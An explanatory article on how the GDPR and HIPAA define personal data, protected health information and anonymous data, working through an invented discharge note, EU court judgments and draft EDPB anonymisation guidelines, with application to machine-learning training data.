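# Personal data, special categories and protected health information: how the GDPR and HIPAA define them and how the definitions apply to machine-learning training data

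## What the two laws cover and how a model uses data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on information about people. It applies only to *personal data*, roughly any information relating to a living person whom someone could identify. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a United States statute, and the privacy rules made under it govern medical records. Those rules apply only to *protected health information* (PHI), roughly identifiable health information held by a health provider, an insurer or one of their contractors.

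The definitions matter to anyone who builds a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of hand-written rules. Developers gather enormous quantities of text, images and records, much of which describes real people. They have to classify this data, and they may also have to classify the model they build from it, which is harder and more disputed.

### An invented discharge note

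Hospitals write a discharge note when a patient goes home. This one is invented:

> Edith Harlow, aged 91, of 12 Mill Lane, ZIP 036xx. Medical record number 4471902. Admitted 14 March 2026. Diagnosis: Erdheim–Chester disease. Wife of the town's former mayor.

Erdheim–Chester disease is a rare disorder of white blood cells. The last two digits of the ZIP code, the American postcode, don't affect what follows. Suppose a US hospital has one copy in its records and an EU hospital has another, identical except for a local postcode.

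The name identifies the patient, and so does the record number for anyone with access to the hospital's files. Thousands of people entered hospital on 14 March 2026 and many patients are 91, but a small town is unlikely to have two women of that age with that disease. Most of the neighbours would recognise her from the remark about the mayor alone.

### Whom the GDPR binds

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. EU directives need national statutes to take effect, but the GDPR is a regulation, and its closing articles, as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, make it "directly applicable in all Member States".

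Whether the GDPR applies to an organisation depends on what it does with data, and mostly not on its size, its sector or whether it makes a profit. Article 2, which appears in the CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, applies the regulation to any automated processing of personal data, and to paper records if they belong to a filing system. *Processing* includes collecting, storing, altering, consulting, using, disclosing and erasing data. A bakery with a customer list on a laptop is processing personal data, and so is a company that downloads web pages to train a chatbot. The narrow exemptions cover activities outside the scope of EU law, some foreign and security policy work by member states, police and prosecution work, and whatever a person does in a "purely personal or household activity". The EU's own institutions follow a separate regulation.

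If an organisation has an establishment in the EU, the GDPR covers processing in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. An organisation with no European presence is also covered when it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. For example, an American company that offers a free chatbot to people in France has GDPR duties to them for the data the chatbot handles.

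The GDPR gives those who handle personal data one of two roles. A *controller* determines the purposes and means of the processing, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. The controller carries most of the duties. A firm can't avoid them by calling itself a processor, because its role depends on who actually sets the purposes and essential means (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, *Beyond Disclosure*, 2026).

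The EU hospital is the controller of Mrs Harlow's note. A software firm that stores the hospital's records as the hospital instructs is a processor. If the firm decides to train its own product on those records, it has chosen a new purpose and becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's obligations.

### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA became law on 21 August 1996 without detailed privacy rules. According to a summary by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the statute gave Congress three years to pass privacy legislation and told the department to write regulations if Congress did not. Congress passed no such legislation in that time, so HHS proposed a rule in November 1999, received more than 52,000 public comments, and published the final version, the *Privacy Rule*, on 28 December 2000. The rule took effect on 14 April 2001, and HHS gave most organisations until 14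 April 2003 to comply, with an extra year for small health plans. People who talk about HIPAA and privacy usually mean the Privacy Rule.

The rule binds three kinds of organisation, which it calls *covered entities*:

- **Health plans**, which include private insurers, most employers' health schemes, and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid.
- **Health care clearing houses**, which convert billing and similar data between non-standard and standard formats.
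- **Health care providers**, from hospitals to single dentists, if they send health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims.

Under the condition on providers, using email does not make a doctor a covered entity, and a therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim can fall outside HIPAA. The list of health plans leaves out car insurers and insurers that provide only workers' compensation, although both hold a lot of medical information. It also leaves out employer plans with fewer than 50 participants that the employer runs itself.

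The fourth category is the *business associate*, a contractor outside the covered entity's workforce whose services to it involve PHI, such as billing, claims processing or data analysis. The covered entity must sign a contract that limits what the business associate may do with the information. At first, only that contract bound business associates, but a 2009 statute and 2013 regulations made them directly liable to the government for complying with parts of the rules.

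According to HHS, an organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules".

So the GDPR follows the data, while HIPAA follows the holder, and the two come apart as soon as the discharge note leaves the hospital. Suppose Mrs Harlow's daughter photographs the US copy and uploads it to a consumer chatbot to have the diagnosis explained. The hospital's copy is still PHI. The chatbot company now has the same words, but it provides no care, pays for none and works for no hospital, so HIPAA does not apply to its copy. (Other American laws, on consumer protection for instance, may.)

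If the daughter does the same with the EU copy, the household exemption covers her but not the company. The company decides what happens to uploads and the note still identifies a living woman, so the company is a controller of personal data about her health.

### How data becomes a model

A developer first assembles a *training set*, the text, images or records from which the model will learn. For a general-purpose language model, this means web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and sometimes users' past conversations. For a hospital tool, it might mean several years of discharge notes.

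Developers then clean the data with programs that strip out menus and formatting, discard spam and remove duplicate pages. Some also delete strings that look like email addresses or telephone numbers. Such a filter might well catch Mrs Harlow's record number, but it would not detect the reference to the mayor.

The developer's software then splits the text into *tokens*, short pieces that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one, and gives each distinct piece a number. "Admitted" might be one token and "Harlow" two. This step hides nothing, because anyone with the list of tokens can turn the numbers back into the text. (In data security "tokenisation" means something else, the replacement of a sensitive value such as a card number with a meaningless stand-in. Splitting text for a model gives no such protection.)

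Training proper adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. They start out random. The software shows the model a stretch of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then scores the prediction by its loss,

$$L = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Say the model has seen "Admitted 14 March" and gives "2026" a probability of 0.02. The loss is about 3.9. Had it given 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. The software works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

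$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. In practice it averages over many passages at once and repeats the procedure across the whole training set. Developers often add a second, shorter round on specialised material, known as fine-tuning, and this is the likeliest way for a hospital's notes to enter a language model. A model that reads X-rays or predicts readmissions takes in pixels or table columns and is usually trained to predict a diagnosis or an outcome instead of the next token, but the adjustment of weights works the same way.

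KC and colleagues observe that a model, unlike a conventional database, need not keep a person's details as a separate record that someone could look up. Each training passage changes a very large number of weights by a tiny amount, and most of what the model learns is general, such as that discharge notes tend to give an admission date. Sometimes a model also retains particular training examples closely enough that someone can recover or recognise them, which is called *memorisation*.

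To produce an output, a model makes the same kind of prediction as in training, but without adjusting its weights. A user types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the weights don't change, a note pasted into a chatbot does not enter the model at that moment. It can enter later if the operator keeps the conversation and adds it to the next training set. Many chatbots now also have a "memory" feature, which saves information from a user's conversations and inserts it into later ones. The user can usually view and delete this information, but nobody can do that with an individual fact in the weights.

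### What turns on classification

If the note is personal data, a controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with the note. Article 6 of the GDPR allows six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party where the person's own interests do not override them. A developer that collects millions of web pages cannot practically ask everyone mentioned in them for consent, so arguments about training data usually involve legitimate interests. Health information needs a further justification.

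The patient also has rights, set out in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*. Mrs Harlow can ask any controller whether it holds data about her, get a copy and have errors corrected. She can demand erasure on several grounds, including that the controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. A controller normally has one month to respond, and can take two more for complex or numerous requests. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and it must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. A controller that did not get the data from her must ordinarily tell her it has the data within a month. If that would take disproportionate effort, it can publish a notice instead, an exception likely to be attractive to anyone training on web text.

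These rights have limits that matter for training. The right to erasure does not apply where it would probably make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it, and a controller that can show it cannot tell which data are hers may decline to act on a request. Requests can also be hard to carry out. The EU hospital can find and correct her file in minutes, but a developer may struggle to find the note among billions of documents, and the model's weights contain no entry to correct.

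Under the current HIPAA rules, set out in eCFR's *PART 164—SECURITY AND PRIVACY*, a covered entity or business associate may use or disclose PHI only as the rules permit or require. A hospital does not need a patient's signature to use her record for treatment, payment or "health care operations", which includes quality improvement. Researchers can use the record without her authorisation if a review board approves a waiver. Most other uses require her written authorisation, as do most sales of the record.

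The US hospital can therefore reasonably argue that training a model on its own notes to improve its own care counts as health care operations. The argument is much weaker if the hospital gives the notes to a company for that company's commercial product. It would then probably have to get patients' authorisations, use the Privacy Rule's research provisions, or share only data that is no longer PHI. Patients can see their records and ask for corrections, but the Privacy Rule gives them no right to have a record erased.

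The third possibility, data that is no longer PHI, explains why so much effort goes into taking data outside the definitions. According to HHS, the Privacy Rule places "no restrictions on the use or disclosure of de-identified health information", and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from OCR, the HHS office that enforces the rule, gives the simple example of a health plan's report that its members' average age is 45. That figure comes from individual records, but nobody could use it to identify a member. A company can publish such data, sell it or train on it without telling the people it came from, subject to whatever other laws and contracts apply. If a hospital works out whose record a de-identified one is, the Privacy Rule applies to that record again.

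Data can meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification or the GDPR's standard for anonymisation without meeting the other. A version of Mrs Harlow's note that is de-identified under HIPAA may still be personal data under the GDPR.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, so that information would not count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position at that point, and negotiations between the institutions cannot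 start until it does. The 2016 definition remains the law until they agree to change it.

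## Personal data under the GDPR

The EU institutions are now arguing over the GDPR's definition of personal data. Article 4(1) defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly", for example through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity.

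The 1995 directive had nearly the same definition. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, divided that definition into four elements in *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007): "any information", "relating to", "identified or identifiable" and "natural person". Data has to satisfy all four to be personal data.

The first and last are the simplest. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads "any information" to cover opinions and assessments as well as facts, whether or not they are sensitive or private. False information also counts, because otherwise the right to have errors corrected would apply to nothing. A "natural person" is a living human being, not a company. If Mrs Harlow dies, the EU hospital's note will stop being personal data about her, though parts of it may still be personal data about her husband. Member states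 can make their own rules for data about the dead.

The words "in particular" and "such as" show that the list of identifiers is open-ended. The 1995 version did not mention names, location data, online identifiers or genetic factors, yet in 2016 the Court held that an IP address could be personal data. No list could cover every detail that might identify someone, such as being the wife of the town's former mayor.

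### Content, purpose and effect

The leading case on "relating to" was brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an open-book paper in strategic finance and management accounting for the fourth time in autumn 2009. He then asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but kept back his exam script, arguing that it was not personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner took the same view and declined to investigate. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

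In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for Nowak, holding that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's exam answers met all three criteria. Their content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, and the institute examining him collected them to judge whether he was fit for the profession. Their use also affected him because failing could keep him out of it. The examiner's comments were the personal data of both Nowak and the examiner, since one piece of information can relate to several people. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

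Ireland and the Commissioner had objected that classifying exam scripts as personal data would give candidates a right to see and correct them. The Court answered that these consequences could not determine whether the scripts were personal data. It added that the right to correction would not let candidates change wrong answers, because a wrong answer accurately records what the candidate did not know.

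Any one of the three links is enough. SCL's *Tissue Samples and Graffiti*, a commentary on the 2007 opinion, explains that the Working Party meant them as alternatives and rejected the narrower British reading of the time, under which information had to affect someone's privacy and a mere mention did not count. (One judgment from 2023 has "content, purpose and effect", but the Court went back to "or" the following year.)

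Information is usually easy to link to a person by its content, as with a medical record. The link is harder to establish when the text is about something else. Nowak's exam answers were about accounting, and in an open-book exam a candidate may take much of an answer from a textbook. The Court still found that the content of the answers was linked to him, reasoning that any exam aims to establish what a particular person can do.

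Information about a thing can relate to a person because of the purpose it is used for. A car's service record describes the car, but if a garage uses it to work out how productive a mechanic has been, the record relates to the mechanic too. Information can also relate to a person because of its effect. If a taxi firm collects the location of its cars only to plan better routes, the data also reveal when each driver takes a break, and the firm could treat one driver differently from another as a result. Both examples come from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party.

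On this reading, very little information can safely be said to relate to no one. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, argued that it was becoming plausible that everything would soon be or contain personal data, partly because almost any information in environments full of sensors is likely to relate to someone by purpose or effect. Information therefore falls outside the GDPR mostly because the person it relates to is not identifiable.

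### Recital 26 and the means of identification

A person is *identified* if the holder of the data has already picked them out, and *identifiable* if they have not been picked out but could be. The test for identifiability is in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles and that courts use to interpret them. The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the controller or by another person. Whether a means is reasonably likely depends on objective factors, such as the cost of identification, the time it would take, the available technology and how that technology is developing. Data that nobody could realistically have used to identify a person in 2016 may therefore be personal data today.

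A person can be singled out without being named. An advertising company may recognise the same browser on forty websites and choose its adverts accordingly. Even if the company never learns who the user is, it has distinguished one person from everyone else and is treating that person differently.

Recital 26 is less clear about data that one party holds and another could decode. The Court considered this situation in four cases between 2016 and 2024.

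**Breyer (2016).** Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites logging his visits. The logs recorded the page, any search terms, the time and the IP address, the number a device uses on the internet. Breyer's address was *dynamic*, meaning it changed with each new connection, so only his internet provider could link it to him. The government kept the logs to fend off attacks and prosecute attackers. A German appeal court had ruled that the address was personal data only if Breyer had revealed his identity during the visit, for instance by entering an email address that included his name.

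The Court of Justice went further in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). The IP address did not identify Breyer directly, but the Court took the word "indirectly" in the directive's definition to suggest that information need not identify anyone by itself. It took the recital's reference to "any other person" to suggest that one party need not hold all the identifying information. Combining the information still had to be a means that someone was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. It would not be if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk was insignificant. German law barred the internet provider from simply giving the website operator the name, but after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain it from the provider. Subject to the German court's checks on German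 law, that made the address personal data for the operator, even if nobody had used this route to identify Breyer.

**Scania (2023).** A German association of vehicle-parts wholesalers wanted machine-readable repair data from the truck maker Scania, including vehicle identification numbers, which are unique to each vehicle. An EU regulation on vehicle approval required manufacturers to share the data, and a Cologne court asked whether this requirement was a "legal obligation", one of the GDPR's six grounds for processing. The question mattered only if a vehicle number could be personal data.

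In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023) the Court held that a vehicle identification number is not personal data as such, but becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a specific person. Registration certificates show the number with the holder's name and address, so a repair business that sees the certificate can make the link. If a company owns the truck, there may be no natural person to link it to. The Court left the Cologne court to decide whether the wholesalers and other independent businesses could realistically make the link. It added that if the number was personal data for them, it was also, "indirectly", personal data for the manufacturer that supplied it.

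Rossello (2024) called this use of "indirectly" deeply puzzling, with good reason. Article 4(1) uses the word to describe how someone identifies a person, but here the Court used it to describe the status of the data. In practice, a company that can't identify anyone from a file may still have GDPR duties when it gives the file to someone who can.

**IAB Europe (2024).** When a website asks visitors to accept tracking, software often encodes their choices in a short string of characters and passes it to companies that bid to show them adverts. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, wrote the rules for one widely used version, the TC String. The Belgian data protection authority decided that the string was personal data and fined IAB Europe €250,000, holding it jointly responsible for the string. IAB Europe replied that it had no access to its members' data and could not match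 a string to an IP address.

The string records a specific user's preferences, so it relates to that user, and together with an IP address it can identify them. The Court held that IAB Europe's need for outside help did not stop the string from being personal data, because IAB Europe could require its members to supply the identifying information (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment*, 2024). IAB Europe disputed that it had this right, but the Brussels court that had referred the case then ruled that the string is personal data, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*.

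**OC v Commission (2024).** In May 2020 OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, issued a press release about a "complex fraud". It did not name the suspect, but it described a promising young Greek scientist whose father worked at the university that hosted her project. It also gave the size of the grant (about €1.1 million) and the agency that awarded it, and mentioned a network of more than 40 researchers. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. She sued the European Commission.

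The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed her claim in 2022, holding that an average reader could not have identified her from the press release. It did not count the journalist, a science specialist who already knew her background, as an average reader. The Court of Justice overturned this in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*. OLAF falls under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's, and the Court interprets the two alike. The judges reasoned that indirect identification always involves extra information, which can come from someone other than the controller. People in her field could recognise her from the combined details. Strangers could find her too, because the agency's website described the roughly 70 projects it funded at Greek institutions, with details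 such as the project leader, the host or the amount. Looking through 70 entries would not take disproportionate effort, especially for journalists, who are the intended readers of press releases and likely to be interested in an accusation of fraud.

The law required her to show only that she was identifiable, not that anyone had identified her. The journalist's success in identifying her did not automatically prove that she was identifiable. The case went back to the General Court, which on 1 October 2025 ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment*, 2025).

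### The absolute and relative views

In *Breyer*, the German court asked the Court of Justice to settle an academic dispute. On the *absolute* view (which the German court called "objective"), data is personal for everyone who holds it if anyone can identify the person. On the *relative* view, whether data is personal for a given holder depends on the means that holder could reasonably use to identify the person, including help from others. The same IP address could then be personal data for the internet provider but not for a website that has no way of getting the name.

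The best argument for the absolute view is that data can move from a recipient who can't identify anyone to one who can. Files leak, and companies sell them or merge. If a file stops being personal data when it reaches the first recipient, the GDPR no longer obliges that recipient to secure or ever delete it, and the file may pass through several hands without protection before it reaches someone who can identify people. The relative view also rewards a company for choosing not to learn who its data describes. The absolute view has some support in the texts, since Recital 26 includes means used "by another person", and the judges in *OC* found no conditions on who that person must be.

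The best argument for the relative view starts from the same recital. If data were personal whenever anyone could identify the person it describes, there would be little point in considering cost, time and technology, because someone who holds the key to a file needs hardly any of them. Almost every record can also be decoded by someone, if only the person it describes, so the absolute view could leave almost no data anonymous. The GDPR's duties are also hard to carry out without knowing whom the data describes. A company that holds only numbers it can't link to people can't find the record of someone who asks for a copy unless it collects more information about people.

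Both sides of the debate over the relative view can find support in the four judgments. The law firm Matheson wrote in *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"* that the Court had not clearly adopted the relative view in *Scania*. IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) presents the association's own case as further support for that view, though IAB Europe benefits if data can be personal for some companies and not for others.

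On balance, the reasoning fits the relative view better, provided the help available to a holder is interpreted broadly. In each case the Court asked whether the holder, or the people it gave the data to, could realistically obtain the missing information. If the internet provider's knowledge had been enough, the Court would not have needed to ask what German law allowed after a cyberattack. *OC* seems the closest of the four to the absolute view, but OLAF had made its text public, so anyone's means of identification were relevant on either view. The Court returned to the dispute in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, which concerned pseudonymised data, meaning data that can be tied to a person only with separately kept information. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming the relative view.

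### Classifying the discharge note

Each item in the EU hospital's copy of Mrs Harlow's note gives a different way of reaching her.

| Item | Kind of identifier | What someone would need to reach her |
|---|---|---|
| Edith Harlow | Name | Usually nothing more |
| Aged 91 | Physical factor | The town, and perhaps one more detail |
| 12 Mill Lane and postcode | Address | The name of the woman who lives there |
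| Record number 4471902 | Identification number | The hospital's files |
| Admitted 14 March 2026 | Not on the list | The hospital's admissions, or a neighbour's memory |
| Erdheim–Chester disease | Physical factor | The hospital's files, or knowledge of her illness |
| Wife of the town's former mayor | Social factor | The names of the former mayor and his wife |

Everything in the note is personal data, because the name identifies her and the rest describes her or her stay in hospital. The last column matters mainly when an item is separated from the name.

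Suppose a nurse writes on an online forum that the hospital has just treated the wife of the town's former mayor. The remark relates to the wife, Mrs Harlow, by its content. Readers who know which hospital it is can identify her by looking up the former mayor's name, which is public, and then his wife's, which a local newspaper or any neighbour could supply. That is less work than searching 70 research grants. If the town has several former mayors with living wives, the patient's age would probably be enough to identify her. The phrase is therefore personal data about Mrs Harlow although it names nobody. It is also personal data about Mr Harlow, who is just as easy to identify.

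The diagnosis is harder to classify. On a slip of paper that records one patient's stay, "Erdheim–Chester disease" is about that patient's health, though the same words in a textbook are not about anyone. The disease is so rare that a search of the hospital's records would probably return a single patient, so for the hospital the slip is personal data even with nothing else written on it. Friends who know of her illness could also recognise her, much as the Greek scientist's colleagues could recognise the scientist. For a stranger who finds the slip in another country, with no hospital's name on it and no access to any files, the slip is still personal data on the absolute view but probably not on the relative view.

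If the slip also mentions the mayor and the town, even the stranger can find her with a short search and learn what she was treated for. That is health information, so processing it needs the further justification in Article 9.

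## Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Organisations often replace names with codes before sharing records about people. Article 4(5) of the GDPR calls this *pseudonymisation*, which it defines as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person "without the use of additional information". This information is usually a list that matches codes to names. The organisation must keep the list separately and protect it, for instance on a server that only two employees can open.

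Under Recital 26, pseudonymised data is still information about an identifiable person if someone could attribute it to that person by using the list that links codes to names. Pseudonymising a file reduces the harm if it leaks, so the GDPR encourages it, but the organisation that holds the list still has all its duties under the regulation. The GDPR does not apply to *anonymised* data, because that data no longer relates to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation can anonymise a copy and keep the original, but the original remains personal data.

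A coded file is harder to classify when its holder does not have the list. The Court of Justice dealt with that situation in September 2025.

### The comments sent to Deloitte

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution on 7 June 2017. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision on whether to compensate them. The SRB passed some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, which it had engaged to value the effects of the resolution. Each comment carried a random code that only the SRB could use to find out who had written it.

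Several shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS agreed. The SRB sued, arguing that Deloitte could not identify anyone and so had received no personal data. The General Court mostly sided with the SRB in April 2023, but the Court of Justice set that ruling aside on 4 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, press release, 2025).

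The Court of Justice first considered whether the comments related to their authors. The General Court had faulted the EDPS for not examining the comments' content, purpose or effect, the criteria from the *Nowak* case about exam scripts. The Court of Justice held that the EDPS did not need to, because everyone accepted that the comments expressed their authors' personal views. An opinion expresses a person's thinking, so it is necessarily closely linked to that person. A complaint or product review that gives its author's opinion therefore relates to the author, whatever else it is about.

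The Court agreed with the General Court on identifiability. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation can effectively prevent anyone but the controller from identifying the person, who is then not identifiable to those others. This is the relative view, subject to the conditions the Court set in *Breyer* and *Scania* about other people's help with identification.

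The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. The Court said that the circumstances of the processing determine whose perspective counts in deciding whether data are personal. The duty to tell people about the recipients of their data is part of the controller's relationship with those people, and it arises when the controller collects the data. The SRB could identify the people who commented at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The ruling makes practical sense because the information is most useful to people while they can still decide whether to comment.

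The Court sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. It also applied its rule about perspective to only one duty. The judgment therefore doesn't settle, for example, whether the GDPR's restrictions on exporting personal data apply when a hospital sends coded records to a research institute in the United States that cannot identify the patients.

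### Whose perspective counts

On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted draft Guidelines 02/2026, which turn the case law into a procedure for deciding whether data is anonymous. They update a 2014 opinion, but a controller that assessed a dataset under that opinion does not have to repeat the assessment. The public consultation was due to close on 30 October, according to Barczentewicz (2026), *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*. The Board may change the July draft described below.

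The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, so the assessor first has to decide whose ability to identify people matters. Usually this means anyone for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous. A company that anonymises data for its own use considers its own ability to identify people, while one that publishes data has to consider everyone who might read it. The assessor can ignore people who have no realistic access to the data and no connection with anyone who does.

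When an organisation processes data on someone else's behalf, whether the data are personal is judged from the other party's perspective. The Board gives the example of an online retailer that sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. Even if the agency cannot identify any customers, the retailer can, so the records are personal data for both of them and the agency has a processor's duties. Otherwise controllers could escape the GDPR by outsourcing, since the contractor's copy would be anonymous and the GDPR would not require the contractor to keep it secure. Under this rule, if Deloitte had been acting only on the SRB's behalf, its inability to identify anyone would not have mattered.

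The Board contrasts the agency with an independent institute that receives excerpts from a hospital's patient records, chooses its own research and never returns the data. The excerpts alone do not identify anyone. Whether they are personal data for the institute is assessed from the institute's perspective.

### Legal bans and contractual bans

The assessor then works out what the holder could realistically do to identify someone, alone or with help. A re-identification technique counts even if a company lacks the skill to use it, as long as the company could easily hire a specialist. The Board warns against relying on a holder's lack of interest in identifying anyone, since motives change and people can identify others by accident. It also expects AI agents to make the techniques cheaper and quicker to use.

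*Breyer* excluded means of identification that the law prohibits. The Board accepts that people generally obey the law, but an assessor has to consider evidence that they won't, such as poor enforcement or earlier breaches in similar situations. In one of its examples, a media company wants to share information with a public authority, and nobody could identify the people in it without other data on the company's servers. The authority would not break into the servers, so the information is anonymous for the authority. But the servers' security is out of date, hackers have broken into the company's systems before, and criminals who intercepted the shared file could break into the servers to identify people. The company decides to upgrade its security before testing again whether the information is anonymous.

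Agreements to share data often forbid the recipient to identify anyone. The Board does not treat such a clause as a prohibition by law, even when it is legally binding, because the parties can revise or ignore it. The clause can strengthen technical measures, to the extent that it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but it can't replace them. An institute that could easily identify people in the data therefore probably holds personal data, even if it has agreed not to identify them.

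An organisation must also consider who might receive the data next. Following the SRB judgment, the Board says that data is personal for a transfer if the holder is reasonably likely to transfer it and "it cannot be ruled out" that the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people concerned. The data then also becomes indirectly personal for the sender, as in *Scania*.

The Board calls assessing every holder separately the *contextual approach*. It follows the legal standard most closely, but it is laborious, and an assessor who overlooks something a holder knows may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. The Board therefore also offers a *simplified approach*, which ignores differences between holders and assumes that if a technique for identifying people and the extra information it needs exist anywhere, someone will combine them. This makes an organisation more likely to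 treat legally anonymous data as personal. The simplified approach is voluntary and does not change the law, so a complainant can't use a failed simplified test to prove that data is personal. An organisation can start with the simplified approach and, if it finds a possible way to identify people, check whether any real holder could use it.

### Three criteria for anonymous data

Data that contains names, email addresses or similar identifiers is not anonymous. For less obvious cases, the European Data Protection Board has three criteria. If the data meets all three under either approach, the organisation can safely treat it as anonymous.

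*No Record Isolation* requires that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person, even if each value is common by itself. On a busy street, many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but perhaps only one is doing both. Unique combinations become more common as a file holds more about each person. Two sexes, 100 ages and 300 diagnoses make 60,000 combinations, so in a file of 5,000 patients, many will have a unique one.

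*No Linkage* concerns matches between a record and information about the same person elsewhere. Adding small errors to the data does not reliably prevent such matches, because some matching methods tolerate errors. Data is likely to meet the criterion if it is not recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with data that is. Answers to an opinion poll may qualify if the poll did not ask about age, sex or home address.

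*No Inference* requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data, and does not follow from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. Someone might infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. This conclusion is about Connor, but it rests on what people in general like, so the statement is still anonymous.

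Statistics can fail this criterion even if they contain no individual records. Suppose a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone who has both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The published total still meets the criterion for people who cannot get the internal report, assuming the missing figures are not available elsewhere.

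Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make data personal. The assessor has to check whether the failure allows someone to single out a person, if necessary by using linked data. If a record matches an entry in another dataset, the assessor combines the two and tests the result against the same three criteria. The combined record may still describe hundreds of people if the match adds only a blood group, but it is personal data if the match adds a name.

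The Board applies this to a research institute's table of patients by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knew these three facts about a person, and knew that the person was in the table, could link that person to their entry. The institute lists those who might realistically see the table, including its staff, hackers, the authorities and people who received it by mistake. It considers it extremely unlikely that a patient's friends or relatives would get hold of a leaked copy. Nobody on its list knows which patients are in the table, so none of them can make the link.

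### With and without one person's record

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's data or only on data about similar people. An assessor can try to trace how the conclusion was reached. If that fails, for instance because the process is opaque, the Board suggests a comparison, which it sets out formally in footnote 43 of the draft.

Let $D$ be the original data and $A$ the anonymisation process, so that $A(D)$ is what the organisation releases. Let $S$ be some property of a man called John Smith, whose data is in $D$. Now make a copy, $D'$, without any data relating to Smith, and run the same process on it. With $I$ for whatever else the observer knows, the comparison is between

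$$\Pr(S \mid A(D), I) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(S \mid A(D'), I).$$

If an observer can infer $S$ equally well from both releases, the inference cannot depend on Smith's records, because $D'$ does not contain them. It comes from what the other people in the data have in common with him. If the observer can infer $S$ only from $A(D)$, the inference depends on his records, and the release relates to him.

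Suppose the EU hospital publishes the average length of stay of its 2,000 patients aged over 85, which is 8.2 days, and Mrs Harlow stayed for 12. Without her record the average would be 8.198 days, so a neighbour who reads the figure would guess that she stayed about eight days whether or not her data were included. Now suppose the hospital also publishes the average stay for each diagnosis. Mrs Harlow is the only patient with Erdheim–Chester disease, so the row for that disease gives her own stay of 12 days and would not exist without her record. A friend who knows her diagnosis can learn from the row exactly how long she was in hospital. Because this inference depends on her record, the table fails the No Inference criterion, at least for people who know her diagnosis.

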